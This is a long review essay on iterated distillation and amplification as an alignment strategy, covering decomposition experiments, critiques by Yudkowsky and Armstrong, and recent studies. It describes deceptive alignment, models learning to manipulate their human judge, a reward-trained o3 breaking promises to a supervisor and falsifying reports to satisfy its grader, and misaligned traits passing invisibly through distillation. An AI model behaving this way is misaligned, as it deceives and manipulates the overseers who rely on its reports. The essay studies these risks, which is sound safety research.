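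By the standard of the 2018 paper, taking twelve times the effort is acceptable. A person with 90 seconds can't do five minutes of reading, so a group of such people that eventually gets the answer has done better than any one member could. The tests were also harder than IDA in one respect: people had to work through the whole tree by hand, whereas in IDA a trained model would answer most subquestions immediately. Ought later added participants with a similar role, called oracles, who had full background information and unlimited time and answered the less interesting subquestions directly.

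The relay results are more worrying. The players failed to find the bug because finding it required understanding the whole program. Adding more players or more ten-minute turns would not help unless someone found a way to split up the search.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of finished answers. For example, participants might judge whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a request to list all the nouns in a sentence, rather than list the nouns themselves.

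Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If an expert or a model can already answer a question well, rebuilding that ability out of small pieces is pointless. Checking an answer, such as a completed Sudoku, is often easier than finding one. Splitting any interesting task also produced enormous trees of subtasks. Finally, when a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, the demonstration doesn't show which imperfect copy is better, but evaluation does. In IDA's terms, Ought had moved from distillation by imitation to distillation by reward.

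In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, while the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, and for each one a new judge had to choose between the experts' answers in the same way. Nobody could lie about quotations from the review, so the quotations were the only evidence a judge could be sure of.

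By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on these experiments for a combined total of over 150 hours a week, but Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. The trees were still too large. In one, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without producing an answer to the original question. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing to win, but many of their tricks suited only the rules of the game or the style of album reviews. Ought's staff decided to devise the strategies themselves and test them on much smaller trees.

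In an experiment reported by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a short argument for the claim, using subclaims to support it and quotations to support each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, given the evidence for it. The argument passed only if every step passed.

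The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. The longer arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four people judged each step. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
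| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Single steps of a longer argument | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| The same longer arguments, with a different pass mark | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The first three rows make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the pass mark for each after seeing the data. For the longer arguments, the best rule passed a step if nearly the lowest of the judges' estimates was above 23%. The last row uses a more ordinary rule, which requires a median estimate above 75%, and most of the benefit disappears. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so small changes to the rule changed the verdicts.

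If every step must pass, such disagreement causes many sound arguments to be rejected, especially long ones. Suppose judges recognise a sound step nine times out of ten and their errors are independent. A sound argument with four steps then passes 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps only 12%. Averaging over more judges reduces random errors, but many of the actual errors were not random.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the film's characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through a review perhaps 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 of them. A judge who accepted the step was reasoning sensibly from the text shown, and ten more judges with the same quotations would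 probably have accepted it too.

True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing a film in a way that shows it is good without ever saying so, and no short quotation can convey that. The factored cognition hypothesis predicts that greater depth helps, and Ought expected larger trees to do better. But its data don't show that the longer arguments did better than a claim with quotations. With the longer arguments, judges accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false one. The conditions were also favourable, because Ought's own employees wrote the claims and had instructions to choose ones that suited a two-level argument.

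Ought had hoped to move on to arguments five levels deep and to claims about whole collections of books. But it ended the experiments around the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters.

### Language models as the helpers

Ought had also begun to automate the splitting. It trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, to break an estimate into parts. For example, one can estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Ought found that the model's splits matched a person's only 15% of the time.

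EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, tested the larger GPT-3 on nested arithmetic such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). When GPT-3 worked through the expression one operation at a time, it got 66% of the easiest problems right, compared with 15% when it answered at once. With two further levels of nesting, these figures fell to 17% and 1.6%. Splitting the problem therefore produced about four times as many correct answers on the easiest problems and about eleven times as many on the hardest. But if a model were trained on the step-by-step answers to the hardest problems, its training data would contain nearly five wrong answers for every right one. The model could still improve if the errors were random, but it would learn any mistake that kept recurring.

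On mathematical word problems, GPT-3 scored 22.5% with an intermediate step and 20.8% without one, while guessing would have scored 20%. EleutherAI suggests that the steps were still too hard because they left out how to turn the story into a calculation.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried the approach on summarising whole books, a task that takes people days. They describe their method as a specific instance of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. A program cuts a book into about 200 passages, each a page or two long, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book. One or two more rounds usually produce a single summary of a few hundred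 words. When the model summarises a passage, its input also includes as many of the preceding summaries at the same level as will fit.

To train the model, people first wrote summaries for it to imitate. They then compared pairs of its own summaries, and reinforcement learning trained the model to write summaries that a reward model predicted people would choose. For the higher levels, people worked from the model's summaries of the lower levels instead of reading the book, which saved a great deal of labour. Reading a book took over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. People could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time that 100,000 judgments and example summaries took.

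For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7, which gave the test the outside check that the training lacked. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human summary, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than people's. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president.

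Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, because mistakes added up on the way to the top. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, summarized this as a marriage proposal. People judging the next summary up could not have caught the mistake, and would not have marked the summary down for repeating it, because they were told to compare each summary only with the text directly beneath it. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the book when something looked wrong, but the model could not read enough text at once.

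Some of the loss came from splitting the book without a purpose. Summarizing a passage leaves out small details before anyone can know which ones will matter. In a side experiment, the researchers added a specific question about the book at every step of the tree. By their own count, this produced correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 from the ordinary summaries. This supports letting a person choose what to ask, as IDA does, over cutting text mechanically. Choosing the question wouldn't fully solve cases like a slowly building resentment between two characters, where every sign is too slight for any one helper to report.

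Training on more of the tree also gave disappointing results. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained at every level. The largest model got noticeably worse after further training on the whole tree. Wu and colleagues did not find out why, and could not rule out a bug. People agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries beneath it were incoherent, so the training signal was probably weaker near the top. Another possible cause is that only about a third of the training tasks used original passages, although passages make up most of the work of summarizing a real book. Because the cause is unknown, these results don't show that higher levels are impossible to train, but IDA needs those levels most.

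The project never reached IDA's distillation step either. No model learned to summarize a book directly, because that would have required a model that could read the whole book at once.

### A million steps

Two results from 2025 and 2026 are more favorable to the premise. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

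Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call to a language model. The call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Several calls answer the same question, and an answer wins once it has k more votes than any other. If each call is right with probability p, errors are independent, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), then the chance of getting all s moves right is

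(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose that one call in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of success, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so reliability takes few extra calls once the steps are small. It takes far more calls when each one has to make many moves, because two long answers rarely match exactly and the votes are split among many different answers.

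MAKER, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model even in 2025, completed all the moves without an error when the winning answer needed a lead of three votes. The errors were not quite independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding overlong or badly formatted replies left fewer moves that several calls got wrong together.

This is strong evidence that small mistakes need not ruin a long chain of work, although they did end the self-training runs of Zhang and Parkes. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can find a good way to split a task, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the split, and they leave open how to discover good splits automatically. No outside check corrected the moves during the run, but the researchers knew the right move for every position, so they could measure the error rate in advance, choose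 the model and k accordingly, and confirm the result.

Voting also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. A Hanoi move meets this condition because the position and the strategy contain everything a helper needs. The claim about high-school activists did not meet it, because the evidence that would have changed the judges' minds was elsewhere in the review.

### Ten thousand agents

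In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, has questioned how OpenAI reached its solution so fast. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw his unpublished work.

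OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. Metz, in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, reports that OpenAI's researchers still did some of the coordinating by passing key ideas between the groups. OpenAI says it used its coding tool Codex to pull together the most useful insights from each group.

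A few people coordinating many copies of a model is close to what Christiano and colleagues had in mind in 2018. But these agents could talk within their groups, run code and search a stored copy of the internet, rather than working on small pieces without context. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). If the 10,000 agents produced all of it, each sent about 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens on average, whereas Ought's judges could read 650 characters. The result is much stronger evidence for teams of agents than for factored cognition. We also can't tell how much working as a team helped, because OpenAI doesn't report an attempt by a single agent with the same total computing budget.

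After the agents had finished, another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and verifying it there. Ought's judges had to decide whether a step followed from what supported it, without needing to understand the whole argument. Lean checks the same thing, and does so reliably because a formal proof leaves nothing implicit.

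With such a check, a large team needs only one member to succeed. Suppose 10,000 agents work separately and each has one chance in a thousand of finding a correct proof. About ten will succeed, and a checker will find their proofs. Without a checker, someone has to pick out those ten, and if the agents voted, a mistake shared by eleven of them would get more votes than the correct proof. A person using IDA to compare transit designs would have no such checker. They would have thousands of reports and could only ask the same copies further questions to help tell which were right.

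## Does a model stay aligned through repeated rounds of training?

A person who asks copies of a model which of a thousand reports to believe needs the copies to be honest as well as capable. If the argument by induction holds, each round of training preserves that honesty. But alignment has to survive every round, so small risks compound. If each round preserves alignment with probability 0.99, and a model that loses alignment never regains it, the probability that alignment survives twenty rounds is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. At 0.95 per round, it is about 0.36. For a 99% chance of alignment after twenty rounds, each round could fail no more than about once in 2,000 times. Nobody has measured the real probability for any version of IDA.

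### Voting among copies

Christiano looked for ways to combine several copies that usually behave well into a group that does so more dependably. He called this reliability amplification. The simplest method is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy errs 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

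That is 2.8%. For a small error rate ε, the majority's error rate is roughly 3ε².

Without a safeguard like this, amplification multiplies errors. Suppose H asks ten copies one question each, each copy independently goes wrong 1% of the time, and any one mistake ruins the answer. The team then goes wrong 9.6% of the time. If the next model copies the team perfectly, the next team goes wrong 63% of the time. If H instead puts each of the ten questions to three copies and takes the majority answer, the first team goes wrong 0.3% of the time and the next 0.03%. In this example, the error rate shrinks each round if it starts below about 1 in 30 and grows if it starts higher.

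These figures all assume independent errors, but three copies of one model have the same weights, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead the others. A 10% error rate might mean that every copy fails on the same tenth of the questions, in which case the majority fails on that tenth too. Voting can even increase errors. On questions where each copy errs 60% of the time, the majority errs 65% of the time.

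Christiano therefore distinguished rare lapses from inputs that would corrupt any copy that read them. As an example of a lapse, he said that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Other copies can outvote one that lapses, but voting doesn't help against an argument persuasive enough to deceive them all. To guard against such inputs, he proposed limiting how much each copy reads, so that testers could search the smaller set of possible inputs for dangerous ones. This limit makes the copies less capable, since one that sees only fragments can't translate as well as a human translator. Critics added that a team of such copies might still carry out a harmful procedure that no single copy could recognise.

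### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed that last worry in a long critique of IDA in March 2018. MIRI published it with Christiano's replies interspersed.

Yudkowsky started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker in a room produces fluent Chinese by following written rules for handling the characters, without understanding any of it. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person also couldn't use the room to express their own taste in restaurants. Similarly, if kind people operate the parts of a computer by hand without being able to follow what it is computing, their kindness can't affect the result.

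Christiano had described the team to Yudkowsky as people who each live for one day and pass messages along, with no one knowing everything the team is doing. Yudkowsky asked how people who can progress from arithmetic to algebra in their one day could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method of training neural networks. He thought they could do so only by running some larger process they didn't understand, in which case they also couldn't tell whether it was using the method for good or ill.

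Christiano replied that he had never relied on aligned parts making an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment arises when something in the system optimises hard for an outcome that nobody wanted. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents can set off harmful optimisation themselves, which would bring back the original problem. He thought the disagreement over whether they can avoid this and still become more capable was about how far thinking can be divided up, and he wanted experiments to settle it.

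Ought's film-review experiment is a small piece of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The judges were honest and reasoned sensibly from what they saw, but an expert still persuaded them of a false claim. However, Ought deliberately included that expert, so the result doesn't show that a team of well-meaning copies would produce a member who argues for false claims.

Yudkowsky also imagined a Go network that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, and a series of new networks, each trained to reproduce the result of a longer run. Without a record of wins and losses, the series can only approach whatever the first network would have produced after running forever. Christiano agreed that amplification likewise does no better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

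IDA attracted Yudkowsky because it relies on imitation. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Training that rewards a property X can produce X along with a hidden Y. An exact copy of a trustworthy person avoids this problem because its output has only the properties that the person's output would have had.

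Real copies are inexact, and how safe they remain depends on the kind of error. A copy that behaves exactly like Paul Christiano with five fewer IQ points is probably still safe. A copy that people can't tell apart from Christiano could have any trait that people can't detect, including a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation would also require too much ability. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Building a Go program that beats a historical master is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for the master's. By the same reasoning, a system that imitated a person perfectly would have to be more powerful than the person. Developers would therefore need a superhuman system whose alignment was unknown before they could use IDA safely.

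Testing such a system might not expose it. Yudkowsky considered a predictor that assigns a one-in-a-million chance to harmful messages where the real person would never send them. Each comparison with what the person writes lowers the odds that this predictor is faithful by only one part in a million, so reducing them a thousandfold takes about seven million comparisons. If each comparison uses a day of someone's work, that is over 19,000 years. The method under discussion was to train a very large number of predictors and discard the unfaithful ones. Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce the number of comparisons to a few per bad predictor, but by then he had lost confidence in the method.

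Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on the main point, that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his approach didn't depend on it. He said it needed informed oversight and training for worst-case behaviour, and that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. Yudkowsky concluded that IDA couldn't produce an aligned and powerful system unless its developers already had one, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

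### Informed oversight and worst-case training

In informed oversight, the overseer learns enough about how a model reached its answer to detect a harmful purpose that the answer alone doesn't reveal. In IDA the overseer is the team, which should be smarter than the model it is training. Christiano suggested that the model could share weights with a second network that generates explanations, so that the explanations can draw on what the model has learned. The overseer of the Rubik's Cube program could then ask what a strange series of memory operations was for, without having to think of phone signals unprompted.

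Christiano expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place". He could accept that as long as nothing in them was working towards harm, because amplification could compensate for a lack of ability. However, an explainer trained to give explanations that satisfy the team has the same incentive to please as a model trained to give satisfying answers. The team also has to be smarter than the model, which it will be only if the earlier rounds went well.

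This kind of oversight covers only the answers that the overseer examines, so a model could behave well on all of them and terribly on an input that first appears after deployment. Ordinary training does little about this because it improves average performance, and one failure in a million barely changes the average. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger adopts Christiano's idea of "acceptable" behaviour as a minimum standard. A model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and scores highly on average, even if its work isn't excellent on every input.

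Christiano hoped to reach this standard through adversarial training, verification and transparency. In adversarial training, a person or another model searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the model trains on what they find. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 experiments, later worked on a test of this approach, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). One model suggested continuations of a text, and a classifier had to block those in which someone got hurt. People used a software tool to help them search for the classifier's failures, and the researchers trained it on the failures they found. Readers can usually recognise an injury, but an adversary testing a transit planner would have to recognise harmful plans that H and the helpers had missed. It would also have to find every type of failure, because missing one could lead to a catastrophe.

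Verification would replace the search with a proof that the model meets some condition on every possible input, but nobody knows how to write down a condition for "acceptable". Transparency means understanding the model's internal workings well enough to see where it would fail. By 2018 Christiano had become more optimistic about both, but he still called informed oversight and worst-case training hard problems, on top of the assumption that amplification works.

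### Armstrong's critique

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, was less worried about distillation. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, also from 2018, he writes that he has "no real objections" to it. He expects it to introduce small errors and thinks whether it works is mostly an empirical question.

He objects to the idea of preserving alignment at all. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. With that power, the same program might do harm. An AI system is therefore aligned on particular tasks and with particular powers. Write T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. Armstrong accepts that developers could probably find a process with this property:

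If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But A[n+1] is meant to do more than A[n] did. IDA needs it to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], and that doesn't follow. If Armstrong is right, the chance of success could fall as the tasks grow, so the constant 0.99 in the compounding example is too optimistic.

Keeping each helper's task small doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a helper needs context to judge side effects. For example, whether someone driving to an important meeting may run over a pigeon depends on whether it is a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. Sending the full context to every helper would defeat the purpose of splitting the task.

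H also depends on copies that summarise information and predict the results of policies. Armstrong compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers. The ministers could lead the king to almost any decision by choosing which true statements to tell him, and a shared bias would be enough for this to happen even if they didn't conspire.

Such a bias could start with an innocent habit. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. The next model learns to produce plans that H likes quickly. Armstrong expects that after about four more rounds, the models would be extremely good at manipulating H, and H would have only corrupted tools for detecting the manipulation.

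Manipulative plans could spread quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of plans are manipulative, H is twice as likely to accept a manipulative plan as an honest one, and each model copies the accepted plans perfectly. The odds of a manipulative plan then double every round, from 1:99 to 16:99 after four rounds (14% of plans) and 1,024:99 after ten (91%). Perfect copying doesn't prevent this, because it passes on the effect of H's choices. Screening the copies for signs of corruption creates a similar pressure, because it also favours corrupted copies that look honest.

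Armstrong was less sure of his last criticism, that anyone who solved these problems would have little need for IDA. He was more sympathetic to a modest version, in which people amplify themselves for perhaps ten rounds and then use the resulting team to work out how to align stronger systems.

### The reply from corrigibility

Armstrong had relied mainly on Cotra's summary, and a commenter on his post replied that it leaves out a central part of Christiano's thinking. The models are supposed to become corrigible, which means that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. They aren't expected to learn everything that H values, and a corrigible model that doesn't know whether a pigeon matters can ask. In principle, this attitude could stay the same while the model's tasks and powers grow, as Armstrong's condition requires.

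Small errors in corrigibility may also be easier to correct than small errors in values. A model with slightly wrong values has a reason to stop people from correcting them, whereas a model that is slightly less corrigible than intended might still let H fix the fault. Such repairs would limit how much the risk builds up over repeated rounds. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of spoiling a good model, but H and the helpers also have a 50% chance of noticing and repairing a spoiled one. The chance that the current model is spoiled then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%. If spoiled models hide the damage well, though, the chance of repair falls towards zero and the risk again builds up with each round.

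The commenter warned that this tolerance might not be real, and that everything depends on H being corrigible too. If H is a religious fanatic who puts the faith above the user's wishes, the models will learn to do the same. Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly tried and failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work. He also argued that people's values are inconsistent, so what the user wants may not be well defined. Christiano saw many possible problems with his own use of corrigibility but didn't see why inconsistent values would be one.

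### Reward, imitation and unintended goals

Distillation by reward gives a model an incentive to fool its judges. Yudkowsky expected a system much smarter than its judges to learn to manipulate them into giving high scores. The danger can grow over the rounds, because after the first one the judges' advisers are themselves models trained for approval. Nobody knows what perfect training by reward would produce, whereas perfect imitation leads in the limit to HCH, whose behaviour one can at least reason about. But imitation is safer only as long as the team being imitated doesn't search for whatever persuades it most. If it does, as H did in Armstrong's example, the model learns to please its judges too.

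Imitation could still produce a misaligned model, because training compares outputs and many different internal programs can produce the same ones. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained model might contain a program that has its own goal, recognizes that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change the goal. Once in use, it would pursue the goal openly. They called this deceptive alignment. In IDA, such a model would match the team's answers and then become a helper on the next team.

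Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against a version of this argument and five others. They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would let humanity die out. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes it towards good imitation.

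Cohen and Hutter give two arguments against deceptive alignment. First, the hidden program would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its choices will affect what happens to it later. Imitation training doesn't require such beliefs, because the program has only ever influenced a short calculation that ends in a prediction. Second, because the model's outputs are accurate, another part of the network must already be predicting what a human would do. During training, the hidden program only has to approve that prediction, which they describe as a trivial task. Training would therefore tend to put the program's share of the network to better use. They don't consider this conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

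The argument about the rock would apply to IDA in any round, because it doesn't depend on whom the model imitates. But the fact that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence about later rounds. A[1] imitates one person, whereas in the example with two helpers A[10] imitates 1,023 people working together, and later models imitate organisations larger than any that has existed. Cohen and Hutter also defend only imitation, and they see an extinction risk from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, so their paper is a warning about distillation by reward.

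### What reward training taught o3

Experiments on OpenAI's o3 give the warning some support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run to measure how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. Observing the model in ordinary training can't show this, because a model trying to score well with the grader and one trying to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

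Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one habit and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. For a habit f, such as using double quotation marks in code, they calculated

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, leadership opposes it) − logit R(leadership wants f, grader opposes it)

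Here R is the share of attempts in which the model does f, and logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases but often failed for the model trained to please users.

The grader's average influence on o3 across 14 coding tests rose during the run. The balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law, included as a control, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then can't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40%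 and 24%. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports gave a similar result. On two of the four main coding tests, however, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

This was a single run with automated graders and no safety training, so it didn't test IDA's repeated rounds or a judge like H. But it is good evidence that reward training can teach a model to follow its judge rather than the people the judge is supposed to represent, and in IDA that model would then advise the next judge.

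The late versions of o3 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in training. Cohen and Hutter consider this kind of belief unlikely to arise from imitation, but o3 had trained on rewards, so the example does not contradict their claim. Developers have also begun to look for such thoughts inside models, much as informed oversight would require. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic ran on the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

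### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copying a model's answers can also transmit traits that the answers don't contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on what remains sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could spread the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

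The effect is most reliable when student and teacher start from the same model. The practical version of IDA, which keeps training a single model, meets this condition.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to give harmful responses on one type of task, then used them to train well-behaved students on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the training answers to the varied prompts, a filter removed any that looked misaligned. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers from students based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The teachers averaged 83.3%, and the original model averaged 6.7%.

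| How the student learned | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| It copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| It matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| It wrote its own answers and the teacher scored each word | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The last method resembles distillation by reward, because the student never sees an answer from the teacher. The teacher's scores alone passed on its faults. Askin and colleagues also filtered out the student's misaligned answers before training on the rest, but this did not change the result.

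The same methods also let well-behaved teachers restore misaligned students almost to their original level of alignment, again through data that had nothing to do with safety. This is encouraging for IDA, since distillation is supposed to pass on the overseer's good intentions along with its answers. But if an overseer has become misaligned, checking its answers won't protect the next model. Realignment may also have been easier here than it would be in IDA, because the students had received extensive safety training before the researchers corrupted them.

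It is unclear how far these findings extend to the largest models. Most of the experiments with open models used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds it only with methods like LoRA. The effect also depends on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the standing instruction it had trained with, but in 12.9% without it. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning on seven further tasks, and according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using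 Text Optimization* (2026), it can even pass between different models if the prompts are broad enough.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, came closest to testing repeated rounds. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy produce numbers for the next one, and repeated this for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The share fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, so after the first generation each copy kept about 90% of the previous copy's share. They also cite an experiment by Roe and colleagues in which seven other traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated training.

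An unwanted trait that nobody selects for may therefore weaken over the rounds, but it can also become harder to see. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instruction, the tenth-generation models didn't mention owls once in 180 answers, so testing them only in this setting would have revealed nothing wrong. Yet their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving models. Adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of its answers under the same conditions.

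The experiment didn't test Armstrong's main worry, because nobody chose among the answers between generations. Each copy also started afresh from the original model, and Vo and colleagues picked two of the three starting models because most of those models' output passed the filter. In IDA, H makes choices in every round. A rare trait that keeps 90% of its strength from one copy to the next will still spread if H is more than about 11% more likely to accept answers that have it.

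## Could the scheme compete with ordinary training?

Even if every round of IDA preserved alignment, developers would still need a reason to use it. Christiano once remarked that anyone can avoid building a dangerous AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so he wanted a safe method that required developers to give up almost nothing. He would pick a particular dangerous method, such as AlphaZero's training with people's ratings in place of the game's result, and ask whether a safe version could do nearly as well.

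This strict standard came partly from worries about competition. If a safe method produces less efficient systems, a company or country that adopts it may fall behind a less cautious rival, and whoever accepts the greatest risk will build the most efficient systems. Governments could require everyone to use the safe method, but Christiano expected this to be difficult within one country and much harder between countries. He thought society would accept some loss of efficiency for safety, and that a smaller loss would make agreement easier.

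He also distrusted forecasts of how large a method's disadvantages would become. Researchers can often tell whether a method has a serious disadvantage, but they can rarely predict its size, so someone who accepts a disadvantage as "probably tolerable" can easily be too optimistic.

Christiano's precise test was whether the share of resources used for alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. Suppose alignment requires extra resources equal to the square root of what the system ordinarily needs. A system that needs 10,000 units then needs 100 more, or 1%, and one that needs 100 million needs 10,000 more, or 0.01%. A method that doubles the computation at every scale fails the test because alignment's share never shrinks. In 2018, IDA roughly doubled the computation, but on puzzles too small to show how the overhead would change with scale.

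### Training cost and finished ability

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separated two meanings of "competitive". A method is training-competitive if a group with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished model can do the work that people want advanced AI for.

One reader's first worry about IDA was that splitting every request among helpers would be far too slow for a commercial product. Distillation avoids this problem because the splitting happens during training and the finished model replies in one pass. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, therefore thought it reasonable to aim for the same running costs as ordinary reinforcement learning. This works only if the finished model keeps most of the helpers' combined ability, but AlphaGo Zero's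 network was much weaker without its search.

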